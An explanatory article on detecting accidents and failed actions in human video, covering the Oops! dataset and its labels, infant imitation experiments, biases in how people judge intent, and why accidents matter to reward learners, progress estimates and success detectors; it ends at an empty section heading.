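# Detecting accidents and failed actions in human video, and what they reveal about intent

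## What is an unintended outcome, and why does it matter to a system that learns goals from video?

Detecting unintentional action is a problem in computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images and video. A program watching footage of a person has to separate the part that went as the person intended from the part that did not. A harder version of the task is to work out what the person was trying to achieve. The problem matters because video of people is abundant and several kinds of machine learning system use it to learn which results people value.

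A clip a few seconds long might show a person pouring coffee into a mug, turning to put the pot back and knocking the mug over with an elbow. Anyone watching will conclude that the person wanted the mug full and upright and did not intend the spill, though neither fact is visible in any frame. A program that infers what people want from what they bring about would wrongly count the spill as a goal, because the person caused it and the clip ends on it. Whatever the person does next, such as reaching for a cloth or pouring again, is further evidence about the original aim.

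### Goals, intentions, actions and outcomes

A *goal* is what a person is trying to bring about, here a mug of coffee to drink. An *intention* is a commitment to do a particular thing, usually as a step towards a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of it: intending to do something later, the further intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, and a camera would not record that intention.

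An *action* is something a person does, as opposed to something that happens to them, and an *outcome* is whatever follows from it, wanted or not. A video often shows a person's actions without showing their goal. In *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) give the example of a person heating a wine bottle with a blowtorch. The viewer can see the heating but has to infer that the goal is to open the bottle.

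Whether a movement was intentional depends on how it is described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry describes the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, this is one action under three descriptions, and it is intentional only under the first two. In the coffee clip, the swing of the arm was likewise intentional when described as putting the pot back, but not when described as knocking over the mug.

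Researchers who work on video mostly avoid this problem by asking when an action becomes unintentional. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, built a dataset from online "fail" videos and asked annotators to mark the moment when actions start to become unintentional, called the *onset of failure*. *Unintentional action* is the part of a video in which events no longer match what the person was trying to do. Short windows of the video are *intentional clips* if they come before the onset, *transitional clips* if they straddle it and *unintentional clips* if they come after it. Programs that look for the onset are usually scored by *localization accuracy*, the share of videos in which the program's guess falls within a set time (1 second or 0.25 second) of a labelled onset. In the coffee clip, the onset is roughly when the elbow hits the mug,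 although one could argue for an earlier moment, when the arm is already on course to hit it.

### Kinds of unintended outcome

A time stamp doesn't show why an action failed, and the reason affects what a viewer may infer. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by asking whether the person had a prior intention to act, whether the actions went as planned, and whether they achieved what the person wanted. Two of the five cases below come more or less directly from those questions.

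In an *execution error*, the plan was sound but the movement went wrong. Examples include knocking something with an elbow, tripping, fumbling, and absent-mindedly switching on the kettle instead of the toaster. The plan is still a good guide to the person's goal.

In a *planning error*, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan rests on a false belief or bad reasoning. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people who lock themselves out of the house because they neglected to bring their keys. Nobody in such a clip stumbles or drops anything, so a viewer can see the failure only by knowing that the person will want to get back in.

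It can be hard to tell a planning error from an execution error. Alanqary and colleagues compare someone who takes one step out of the door before turning back for the keys with someone who gets as far as the bus stop. An observer might see the single step as a mistaken action, while the walk to the bus stop looks more like a mistaken plan. The researchers also allow for a third kind of error, a temporary mistake about the goal itself. For example, someone spelling a word with lettered blocks may have a misspelling in mind and build that.

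A *failed attempt* is an action that does not reach its goal, as when a person jumps for a high shelf and falls short. Unlike the previous two categories, which describe causes, this one describes a result, so a clip can belong to it and to one of the others. The jumper may have mistimed the leap or misjudged the height, or neither, if the shelf was too high for anyone that size.

An action can also fail because of outside interference, even when the person's plan and movements were both fine. Suppose the elbow never touches the mug, but a dog runs into the table. Reason's 1990 definition of error, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, excludes failures that come from "the intervention of some chance agency". Interference isn't always due to chance, though. One Oops! video shows two children in a competitive game, where one child's success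 guarantees the other's failure.

The last case is a side effect that a person foresaw but did not seek. Someone grinds coffee at six in the morning knowing that the noise will wake a flatmate. The noise is neither an accident nor the goal. Philosophers have studied this distinction closely because some of them think it affects which actions are permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* entry contrasts a terror bomber, who aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who aims at a military target and foresees the same number of civilian deaths. Film of the two raids might look identical even though the bombers' aims differ.

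Ordinary usage does not help much with foreseen side effects. In another philosophical example, a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. According to the encyclopedia's entry on intention, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, even though he neither intended nor desired the harm. For a system that learns goals, the safest interpretation of a foreseen side effect is that the person was willing to tolerate it on that occasion. The system should not learn that the coffee drinker likes waking people, or group the noise with the spill as something outside the person's control.

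Definitions of these categories vary, which matters when comparing datasets. Epstein and colleagues count physical interference, limited visibility and limited knowledge as imperfect execution, and reserve planning errors for problems such as flawed goals and inadequate reasoning. Under the definitions above, acting on a false belief is a planning error, and the dog example is not an error at all. The philosopher J. L. Austin drew a related distinction between "mistake" and "accident". A man who shoots his neighbour's donkey because he thinks it is his own has made a mistake. If he aims at his own donkey but the animals move as he fires and he shoots his neighbour's, it is an accident. Hansen and Chemla, in *Linguistic Experiments and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, tested several of Austin's distinctions experimentally and found support for this one, though not for all the others.

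Research on recipes and assembly jobs also uses the term *procedural mistake* for a departure from the correct steps of a task, whatever its cause. There may be no visible mishap, since the person may only have left out a step. James Reason expects omissions to be the most common type of error, because an intended step can be lost when the person forms the plan, holds it in memory, carries it out or checks the result.

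In a lucky accident, a person gets what they wanted by a route they did not plan. Davidson imagined a would-be killer whose shot misses but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim. A gentler example, from the entry on intention, is a person who intends to skip breakfast and does, but only because they forgot about it. Both outcomes would pass a check on the final state because they match the person's goal, but neither person brought the outcome about intentionally. A system that copied the method as well as the goal would learn from Davidson's example that shooting wide is a way to achieve the shooter's goal.

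Conversely, a deliberate act can look like an accident. A stunt performer may fall off a ladder on purpose, and the more skilled the performer, the harder it is to tell that the fall was planned. Pranks are even harder to label because the people in the clip have different intentions. If someone loosens the lid of a salt shaker and a friend empties it over dinner, the spill is a success for the prankster but an unintentional action by the friend.

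How bad an outcome looks is a poor guide to what caused it. Reason warns against assuming that an error's causes match its effects in size. Switching on the wrong kitchen appliance is psychologically much like a slip that an operator might make at the controls of a nuclear plant. Most errors have no significant consequences, and many go unnoticed, even by the person who made them.

### Systems that learn from the behaviour shown

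Three kinds of system turn video into a judgement about what is worth achieving, and an accident affects each of them differently.

A *reward learner* uses behaviour to infer a score for how desirable states or actions are. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as high a score as it can. Writing such a score by hand is difficult for most everyday tasks, so researchers try to infer it from what people do. The classic approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as looking for rewards that explain demonstrated behaviour. Typically, a reward explains what someone did if doing it would have been a good way to earn that reward. The trouble is that this assumes, before any video is analysed, that the person was reasonably good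 at getting what they wanted.

Cognitive scientists use a closely related idea called *inverse planning*, which means inferring a person's goal by asking which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) observes that much earlier work on inferring goals assumed people act optimally. Many models do allow for some error, usually by adding random noise to the choice of each action. Alanqary and colleagues object that this fails to capture higher-level mistakes. Noise can account for a stray step, but it poorly describes the consistent series of choices made by a person who calmly walks out without the keys.

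A *progress estimate* is a learned number that measures how close a video frame is to the completion of a task. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, give the example of a person who picks up a spoon and holds it beside a tray. The number starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the spoon is in place. A robot can then earn reward for raising the number. Training the estimate requires labelled frames, and labelling every frame by hand is slow. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, report that the most common automatic method treats later frames of successful demonstrations as closer to completion. The label can simply be the share of the running time that has passed, as *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses for the parts of a successful run away from any retry.

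Measuring progress by elapsed time is a fair approximation for a clean demonstration. But if a clip of someone spilling coffee is labeled a success, the puddle gets the highest score in the video. Accidents are only the clearest case. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) points out that demonstrations contain hesitation and overshooting, so a later frame can be nearer in time to the end of the task and physically further from a successful state. A pause also counts as progress, because the score rises with time.

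A *success detector* is a model that judges whether a video shows a stated task being completed. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes one that takes an instruction and ten frames of a robot's attempt and returns the probabilities of success and failure. Some success detectors are adapted from *video-language models*, general models that take video and text and answer in text. Success detectors don't assume that an attempt succeeded, because "failure" is one of their possible answers, but somebody has to state the task first. Given the instruction "fill the mug with coffee", a good detector should pass the coffee clip if it stops just before the elbow and fail it if it runs a second longer. It cannot learn from the clip that the person wanted coffee, and it has no reason to give a lower score when the task is completed by accident.

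There are good reasons to assume competence. The assumption holds for most footage. Epstein and colleagues note that the people in ordinary action datasets are usually competent, which tilts those datasets towards successful outcomes. The assumption is also needed to infer goals, because behaviour narrows down the possible goals only if people mostly do what serves their ends. If people might fail in any way at any moment, the coffee clip fits a person who wanted coffee, a person who wanted a wet counter and a person who wanted nothing in particular. So a designer can't just drop the assumption, and needs some way of telling where it fails.

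### Failure as contamination and as evidence

A detector of unintentional action can be used to clean training data. Videos of people doing what they meant to do also contain accidents such as spills, and a reward learner may mistake these for intended outcomes. If the detector finds where a failure begins, the designer can cut the video there or give the later frames less weight. This takes only a reliable time stamp, not an account of what the person wanted. A spill that the detector misses stays in the training data, and if it flags a stunt or a deliberate movement that looks clumsy, the learner loses a true example of something a person chose to do.

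The other use treats failure as evidence of the goal that the person missed. When an action succeeds, the action, its result and the person's goal all match, so a model can do well by recognizing the action without representing the goal. Epstein and Vondrick hypothesize that models need examples of failure to learn the difference between the action and the goal. To test goal prediction, they had annotators watch Oops! videos and answer two questions, "What was the goal in this video?" and "What went wrong?" For the coffee clip, the answers would be something like "to pour a coffee" and "the mug got knocked over". A reward learner has the most to gain from the first answer, which a cleaning tool never has to produce.

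The two uses can conflict. The frames after the onset show the unwanted outcome, but they also show the person reacting to it by grabbing for the mug, wiping up with a cloth, and trying again to pour. Cutting the video at the onset removes the reaction along with the spill. Keeping those frames helps only if the system can distinguish the spill from the response to it, which requires some understanding of what the person was trying to do.

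## How do people tell an accident from an intended act?

Children can tell from an early age that a spill was unwanted. Toddlers can't yet explain what another person was trying to do, but psychologists can give them the objects that person used and watch what they do. Some of these experiments later inspired the work on video.

### Infants and failed attempts

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five unfamiliar toys. One was a dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull, another was a box with a recessed button that a stick could press to sound a buzzer, and a third was a cylinder with a string of beads to drop into it. Ten children watched an experimenter complete the intended action three times with each toy. Another ten saw only failed attempts, in which his hand slipped off the dumbbell, the stick missed the button, or the beads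 fell outside the cylinder. He gave no sign of failure in his face or words. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

The children who had seen only failed attempts performed the intended act in 80% of trials (40 of 50), compared with 76% (38 of 50) for those who had seen it succeed. The rate was 24% for children who saw no demonstration and 20% for children who watched the experimenter handle the toys in unrelated ways. Those who had seen failures were also about as quick as those who had seen successes, so they probably weren't working out the act by trial and error.

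In a second experiment, with sixty more children of the same age and only the dumbbell, half saw a person's hands slip off it and half saw mechanical pincers make much the same movements. Both groups watched closely, but 60% of those who saw the hands pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who saw the pincers. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers interpret people's movements, but not those of inanimate objects, in terms of goals. That may be too strict, because infants in *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent* lifted a geometric shape over a barrier that it kept knocking into, which suggests that a human body isn't always necessary.

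A more awkward possibility is that infants worked out the intended act from the toys themselves. In *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) pointed out that a child who sees beads touch the rim of a cylinder may learn that the beads go in the cylinder without thinking about what the adult wants. They built replicas of the toys and added two demonstrations. In one, a screen hid the adult's actions, so the infants saw the toy only before and after. In the other, the adult held the two parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds (or held the dumbbell still) and then put them down. The table compares how often infants in the 1995 and 2002 experiments produced the intended act within 20 seconds.

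| What the infants saw | 1995, age 18 months | 2002, age 19 months | 2002, age 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts only | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| The toy before and after, actions hidden | – | 48% | 39% |
| The parts held close together | – | – | 48% |
| Unrelated handling | 20% | 25% | – |
| No demonstration | 24% | – | – |

In the 2002 experiments, infants who saw failed attempts did not do significantly better than infants who saw either of the new demonstrations. Among the 19-month-olds, the first thing an infant did with a toy was the intended act in 60% of trials after a successful demonstration but only 32% after a failed one. If the infants who saw failed attempts had understood the goal from the start, they would probably have done the intended act first.

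This doesn't refute Meltzoff's interpretation. Each group had only ten infants, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Huang and colleagues report that Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) replicated the original finding at 18 months but not at 12 months, and found that showing infants only the end state worked less well than showing them failed attempts. The toys' design also doesn't easily explain why the pincers had so little effect, since the dumbbell was the same in both conditions. Most likely, toddlers are guided by both the adult's failures and the objects themselves. A vision model could rely on the objects too. If it predicts that someone fumbling with beads beside a cup wants them in the cup, it may have learned about people's goals or only that things go in cups.

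Researchers also dispute which mental state the task measures. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* reports that autistic and typically developing children were equally able to complete an adult's failed acts, and discusses the objection that such tasks may test understanding of desires rather than intentions. This matters less for a reward learner, which has to learn what the person wanted.

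Younger infants can make some sense of a reach that falls short. Brandone and Wellman (2009) studied this ability, and *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026) relies on it in a scene made for 9-month-olds. One hand lines up three blocks and reaches for a fourth, but a second hand gets in the way. For comparison, the researchers edited the fourth block out of the same footage, leaving the first hand nothing to reach for. Because the hands move identically in both versions, a program that analyzed only the hands could not tell the versions apart.

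*Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998) reports the experiment closest to a reward learner's problem. Twenty infants watched an adult perform two-step actions that made something interesting happen. The adult said "There!" with some actions and "Woops!" with others, and the infants copied almost twice as many of the "There!" actions. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* includes a later version of the task. The experimenter says "Whoops!" while flapping the top of a box, then "There!" while pressing a purple button, and a flap opens to reveal a fish. To pass, a child must press the button and leave the top alone.

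So infants already filter what they copy. It is less clear whether they recognised the accidents as accidents, because the adult labelled every action aloud. An infant who just preferred actions that came with a satisfied-sounding word would behave the same way.

### The cues

When nobody tells adults whether a movement was intended, they judge by its form and timing. Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues (2025), in *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, showed adults clips of a finger strapped to a button and told them that in some clips the person pressed the button and in others a device pulled the finger down. In fact, the device did not work, and an experimenter controlled the button in every clip. In the first half of the session, participants called the movement intentional 72% of the time when the finger was bent, as it would be for pressing, and 25% of the time when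 it was straight. When asked how they had decided, they mentioned posture, when the movement began and how fast it seemed.

The path of a movement is also a clue to intent. According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, people usually reach for things as directly as they can, and infants use this. When a video of a reach stopped partway, 6- and 9-month-olds looked longer at a picture of the hand holding a different object than at one of it holding the object it had been heading for. A stumble or a fumble breaks a smooth, direct path, which is probably why it stands out. Gaze probably helps too, since someone looking at the coffee pot when their elbow hits the mug was presumably not aiming for the mug.

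Other cues come from what the person does next. According to *A construct divided*, infants expect by eight months that people will show positive emotion after reaching a goal, so a wince or a groan suggests that the person missed it. Reactions can mislead, since people sometimes laugh at their own falls. Trying again is better evidence because repeated misses can show where the person was aiming. Meltzoff's experimenter missed the button to the left, then to the right, then too high, so the button was roughly in the middle of the three misses. Reaching for a cloth after a spill suggests that the spill was unintended, but it is weaker evidence of what the person wanted to do.

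Viewers also know what people normally want, which is usually enough to tell an accident from an intended act without studying the movement closely. For example, few people want to spill coffee on the counter. But this knowledge also makes unusual goals hard to recognise. In *What Are They Up To?*, researchers biased observers' expectations about what an actor would do. The observers then recognised unlikely intentions less often, even when the video contained plenty of visual information.

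Some of these cues are harder for a machine to use than others. A detector that works from silent frames will miss the "Woops!", and one that has to raise an alarm as an action goes wrong can't use the cloth, which appears only afterwards.

### Biases in judging intent

People may also lean towards seeing intent. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that adults judge every action intentional by default and need extra mental effort to conclude that it was an accident. Her participants read ambiguous sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and decided whether the person had acted on purpose. Those who had to answer quickly chose the intentional reading more often. When other participants described the actions in their own words, they tended to describe them as intentional, even for sentences that usually describe accidents, such as "She broke the vase".

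Later work challenges the idea that people see intent automatically, by default. If recognising accidents takes effort, people whose minds are busy should see more intent. Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, tested this in two experiments by loading participants' working memory, and found no effect. Results from the finger clips also count against a default, since participants called slightly under half the movements intentional, averaged over the two postures. When the finger was straight, they were also quicker to answer "unintentional" than "intentional", though a default should make "intentional" the quicker answer. Tidoni and colleagues argue that viewers check whether the posture fits the goal and base their answer on that.

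*Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) reports five studies in which people judged concrete, low-level behaviour to be intentional whatever they knew about the person's state of mind. This did not hold when the behaviour was described more abstractly, which suggests that the wording of the question put to annotators could change their answers.

Playback speed can also change whether viewers think an act was intended. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) showed people surveillance footage of a real murder or replays of violent contact in professional American football. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, slow motion made the actions seem more intentional, partly because viewers felt that the person had had more time to act. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely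 to Convict* (2016) reports that telling viewers how much time had really passed weakened the effect but did not remove it. Showing people both speeds also reduced the bias without eliminating it. The researchers used their data to simulate 1,000 juries and estimated that 39 would start out unanimous for conviction after watching at normal speed, compared with 150 after watching in slow motion.

In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) replicated the effect with four basketball fouls, though it was modest. Ratings of intent rose significantly at quarter speed but not at half speed, and showing the playback speed on screen did not reduce the rise.

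Results from professional referees are mixed. Spitz and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, found that slow motion led referees to choose more severe sanctions. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, objected that the sports experiment by Caruso and colleagues had used a single tackle and online participants with no special expertise. They showed 60 incidents to 80 elite English football officials, who judged 54% of them deliberate in slow motion and 56% at normal speed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slow motion did, however, help the officials distinguish more clearly between yellow-card and red-card offences.

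That comparison is also flawed because every clip lasted six seconds, so the slow versions covered only a second and a half of play and left out most of the build-up. Either way, I doubt expertise would protect the average annotator, since experienced referees don't usually label internet videos.

Who is on screen may also affect viewers' judgments. In *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent*, non-Black participants judged a Black actor more harshly than a White one in one situation, where the actor had meant to kill but the death came about by luck. The case resembles Davidson's would-be killer and the wild pigs, and viewers are most free to infer an intention for themselves in cases like these.

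### Perceived intent as the reference

Researchers score detectors of unintentional action against human labels, which record perceived intent. The annotators of Oops! watched strangers in online videos and had to infer what those strangers meant to do. Hüttner and colleagues acknowledge that no objective measure of true intent exists, so slow motion might make people see too much intent, or normal speed might make them see too little.

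Controlled experiments have the same problem. Meltzoff acknowledges in a footnote that his experimenter was only pretending to try and made every slip on purpose. The toddlers who pulled the dumbbell apart therefore read the impression he gave correctly but were wrong about what he was doing. A detector trained on their judgements would make the same mistake and get a high score for it.

Viewers can almost always tell whether someone meant to knock over a mug, so a detector that matches their judgment is very probably right. A match is weaker evidence that the detector is right when the video shows a staged fall or a hard tackle, because viewers misjudge intent more often in those cases. Comparing annotators' labels exposes careless labeling, but not a bias that all the annotators share.

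The direction of such a bias is hard to predict. A pull towards intentional explanations would lead annotators to label some accidents as deliberate, but people labelling "fail" videos expect something to go wrong, which could lead them to see failure in a deliberate stunt. Playback speed may also affect the labels, because an annotator who steps through a clip frame by frame to find the onset of failure is in effect watching it in slow motion. Participants in the slow-motion experiments judged how intentional an action looked, not when it stopped being intentional, so those experiments don't show whether slow viewing shifts the labelled onset.

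## What do the datasets contain, and what do their labels record?

Research on unintentional action in video depends heavily on the Oops! dataset. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) knew of no other dataset on the subject when they wrote *Probabilistic Temporal Modeling for Unintentional Action Localization*, and several newer datasets reuse Oops! clips. What the Oops! annotators saw and the question they answered therefore limit what most detectors can learn.

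### Building Oops!

Epstein and colleagues started from YouTube channels that stitch together "fail" videos by many different amateurs. A compilation runs unrelated clips into each other, so the researchers used scene-detection software to find the cuts. They threw out scenes shorter than 3 seconds, which were probably incomplete, and scenes longer than 30 seconds, which probably contained several clips because the software had missed a cut. They also cropped the borders that appear when an upright phone video goes into a widescreen compilation. The result was 20,338 clips lasting over 50 hours in total, with a median length of 7.6 seconds and a mean of 9.4. (The data page that Epstein and colleagues put online gives 20,723 clips but the same lengths.)

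The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and accepted only people with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more. Three workers labelled each video, marking when the failure began and answering whether the video contained any unintentional action. The researchers removed clips in which most workers saw no failure. They also removed clips in which the failure came at the very beginning or end, since that suggested a badly placed cut.

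The labelled clips are split into 7,368 for training and 6,739 for testing. About 6,200 others have no labels, because Epstein and colleagues mainly wanted to test how much a program could learn from unlabelled video. Later researchers have not always used the same clips. Xu and colleagues count 4,674 labelled training videos and 3,593 test videos, so a small difference between two papers' scores may come from the videos rather than the methods.

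How the clips were selected matters more than their exact number. Each clip had been judged a fail before any annotator saw it, and most of those that didn't show a failure were then removed. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) surveys 37 video datasets of accidents, hazards and other harmful or abnormal events, and lists the lack of failure-free clips among the limitations of Oops!. A program tested on Oops! has to find when something goes wrong, but doesn't have to decide whether anything does. The clips are also short, and few failures occur near the start or end, so a program that always guesses the middle of the video is within a second of a label 53.1% of the time. A kitchen camera would record hours of uneventful cooking for every spill, and Oops! can't be used to measure how many false alarms a detector would raise on such footage.

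### From one timestamp to three classes

Annotators marked a point in time, but most detectors learn to classify short windows of video. Epstein and colleagues cut each test video into one-second windows, starting every quarter of a second, and classified each window by its position relative to the mark.

Suppose the coffee clip lasts 8 seconds and the annotator marks 5.1 seconds, when the elbow hits the mug. The clip yields 29 windows.

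| Window starts at | Windows | Class | What the person is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4.0 s | 17 | Intentional | Pouring, then turning to put the pot back |
| 4.25 to 5.0 s | 4 | Transitional | Swinging the arm into the mug |
| 5.25 to 7.0 s | 8 | Unintentional | Watching the spill, then reaching for a cloth |

Nobody reviewed the windows individually. If the person reaches for the cloth at 6.5 seconds, that movement is labelled unintentional even though it is deliberate. The same problem affects every recovery in the dataset. A detector trained on these classes therefore learns to recognise the period after something has gone wrong rather than unintended movements.

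### How closely annotators agree

The three marks on a typical video lie close together, with a median standard deviation of 6.6% of the video's length, or about half a second. In the coffee clip, the marks could fall at 4.6 seconds, when the arm is moving toward the mug, at 5.1, when it touches the mug, and at 5.6, when the coffee spreads across the counter.

Epstein and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it falls close enough to any of the marks, because some videos contain more than one failure. With the three marks above and a tolerance of 1 second, any guess between 3.6 and 6.6 seconds would be correct, a range that covers more than a third of the clip. With a tolerance of 0.25 seconds, the accepted range shrinks to 1.5 seconds.

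Epstein and colleagues had the test set annotated a fourth time to measure human performance. The fourth annotator came within 1 second of at least one of the three earlier marks in 88.0% of videos, and within 0.25 second in 62.1%. They describe this as high agreement, and it is for a question about strangers' intentions. Still, in about one video in eight, a person who had watched the whole clip was more than a second away from all three marks.

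Xu and colleagues are much more critical and call the annotations unreliable. In one example, a man falls while doing push-ups. One annotator marked the moment he gets up, another the moment he pushes down, and the third the fall itself. In another example, a boy falls into the water while throwing a fishing net, and the three marks are at the start of the throw, the turn of his body and the fall. The annotators disagree about which event was the failure, so more careful timing would not remove the differences.

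Some newer datasets have stricter rules for annotator agreement. According to Vasileva, clips in SPRINT, a recent accident dataset, are labeled again whenever three annotators differ by more than half a second. At least half of the Oops! clips would fail that test, since three marks with a standard deviation of half a second span nearly a second or more.

How much the differences between the marks matter depends on the use. A designer who wants to cut a video before the spill can take the earliest of the three marks and lose half a second of harmless footage. But in the fishing-net video, cutting at the earliest mark would remove the throw, the only part that shows what the boy was trying to do.

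### What the mark means

Epstein and colleagues asked when actions start to become unintentional, which treats the start of failure and the end of intentional action as one moment. The two roughly coincide in the coffee clip, but in many accidents they don't. For the person who leaves the house without their keys, pulling the door shut is intentional, and it is also the failure. An annotator could reasonably mark the moment the door closes or the moment the person starts patting their pockets, but the person doesn't stop acting intentionally at either one. Any planning error in Oops! raises this difficulty.

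Outside interference gets the same label, as when a bird swoops at someone whose own movement has not yet gone wrong. The researchers sorted 270 videos, a little over 1% of the dataset, by hand into nine causes, including slippery surfaces and other environmental factors, unexpected interventions, limited visibility and limited knowledge (such as not understanding that fire is hot). The labels for the other videos record a time but no cause.

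The mark is also assigned to the video, not to a particular person in it. A reward learner that discounted everything after the mark would therefore discard the winner's success in the children's competitive game and the prankster's success in the salt-shaker prank.

Hindsight may also shift the times that annotators mark, since annotators of accident videos usually know how the clip ends. Vasileva showed three raters dashcam footage up to a given moment and asked whether they would issue a warning then. In 29% of 120 clips, a majority of raters first warned before the onset of danger recorded by the dataset's annotators. Some of these early warnings were probably false alarms, since a majority also warned at one of the two earliest moments in 10% of clips with no hazard. The rest suggest that people can anticipate danger earlier than a retrospective label implies.

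An Oops! label does not record what the person wanted, so anyone who needs that information has to add text. Epstein and Vondrick added questions about goals, and W-Oops, a derived dataset, has labels for the intended and unintended activities in a smaller set of clips. BlackSwanSuite, FunQA and UAL-Bench, which test video-language models on surprising or accidental events, also pair videos with text.

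### Failures performed on request

Something-Something, a dataset of people handling everyday objects, puts the goal in the label for at least some of its failures. In *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) gave online workers a label with blanks in it, such as "Dropping something into something", and asked them to choose the objects and film themselves doing it. Usually, videos are collected first and labelled afterwards. The first version had 108,499 clips in 174 classes. The second has 220,847 clips in the same classes and comes with captions. According to *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning* (2018), the actors themselves name the objects in these captions. Qualcomm's *Something-Something v. 2 Dataset* page reports that five crowd actors checked each clip and only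 clips accepted by all five were kept.

About twenty of the classes involve pretending, for example to pick something up or throw it. Goyal and colleagues included them so that programs couldn't rely on hand movements alone. The hands move in much the same way in real and pretended actions, so a program has to check what happened to the object. A handful of other classes are failed attempts, such as "Failing to put something into something because something does not fit" and trying to pour a drink but missing the container. Labels like these give both the aim and the mishap, and a reward learner would need both in order to learn from a failure.

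However, the actors were trying to fail. Someone who misses the glass as instructed has done what they intended, much as Meltzoff's experimenter did when he let his hand slip off the dumbbell. A deliberate miss may also look different from a real one, because the actor expects it and has probably put something down to catch the water.

Research on falls suggests that staging matters. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) trained the same model separately on several datasets of staged falls, then tested each version on genuine accidents. On a measure that penalises both missed falls and false alarms, the version trained on the Le2i dataset scored 100 out of 100 on other staged clips from that dataset but 58.8 on genuine falls. A version trained on another dataset dropped from 72.9 to 16.9. The settings, cameras and people also differed, so the drops can't be attributed to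 staging alone, but a model that recognises staged falls may not recognise real ones.

Two of Something-Something's classes, one for wiping something off a surface and one for twisting something, also combine pretending with failing. This matters for learning people's goals, because someone who tries and fails to wipe off a stain wants a clean table, while someone who pretends to wipe it off may not care about the table at all. In a simplified ten-class test, Goyal and colleagues grouped pours that miss with successful ones under "Pouring something". That is a sensible way to test whether a program can recognise pouring, but the label no longer records whether the drink ended up in the glass.

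Labels for an object's state before and after an action distinguish success from everything else, but they don't distinguish failure from pretence. *Precondition and Effect Reasoning for Action Recognition* (2021) adds such labels to the Something-Something classes, so that closing something starts with it open and ends with it closed, while pretending to close it starts and ends with it open. When someone tries and fails to close a jammed drawer, the drawer also starts and ends open.

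### Ordinary footage and newer accident datasets

Some ordinary video datasets, in which people mostly succeed, record intentions. *IntentQA* (2026) has 16,297 questions and answers about 4,303 videos of everyday social activity, but it wasn't built around accidents. A program trained on it could learn why people do things without learning much about what it looks like when those things go wrong. Cooking and assembly datasets do include mistakes, which annotators can identify by comparing the person's actions with the steps of a known task.

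The recent accident datasets closest to Oops! are partly made from it. Schneider and colleagues took 818 Oops! videos with visible falls, checked them by hand and labelled them frame by frame in 16 classes. Falling and lying down are separate classes, as are having fallen and lying on the floor by choice. These classes describe movements and postures, but telling them apart often depends on whether the person meant to be on the floor. *SAFER-Activities* (2026), a newer set of fall recordings, likewise has separate classes for "fall", "unstable" and "lie down". Neither dataset has labels for what the person was doing before they fell, such as reaching for a shelf.

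*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 71 Oops! clips in a test of whether AI models can warn people of danger. It marks both the earliest frame that would justify a warning and the first frame of the accident, whereas Oops! marks only one moment. In the coffee clip, the warning frame might be when the arm starts to swing towards the mug, and the accident frame when it hits. The median gap between the two frames in the Oops! clips is about 2 seconds. That is probably longer than in Oops! as a whole, because the researchers excluded accidents that nobody could have predicted or prevented and reviewed clips with very short gaps. Even so, the gap shows how much can happen around the one moment that Oops! marks.

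Zhao and colleagues also excluded deliberate stunts and staged events, using two AI models and then human reviewers. The models approved 420 Oops! clips, of which 71 reached the final set. Because the reviewers applied all the other criteria at the same time, we can't tell from these figures how much of Oops! is staged. A designer who wanted to remove stunts from training data could use the same procedure.

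Three other new datasets concern safety, which is further from the question of intent. SPRINT and RiskCueBench use real footage of developing danger. HomeSafe-Bench uses simulated or generated household scenes, and Vasileva points out that the signs of trouble in these scenes depend on the generator, not on real physics. Danger is a poor substitute for unintended action. Spilling coffee is an accident but rarely an emergency, and someone who deliberately rides a bicycle off a roof may be in great danger.

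### Availability and licences

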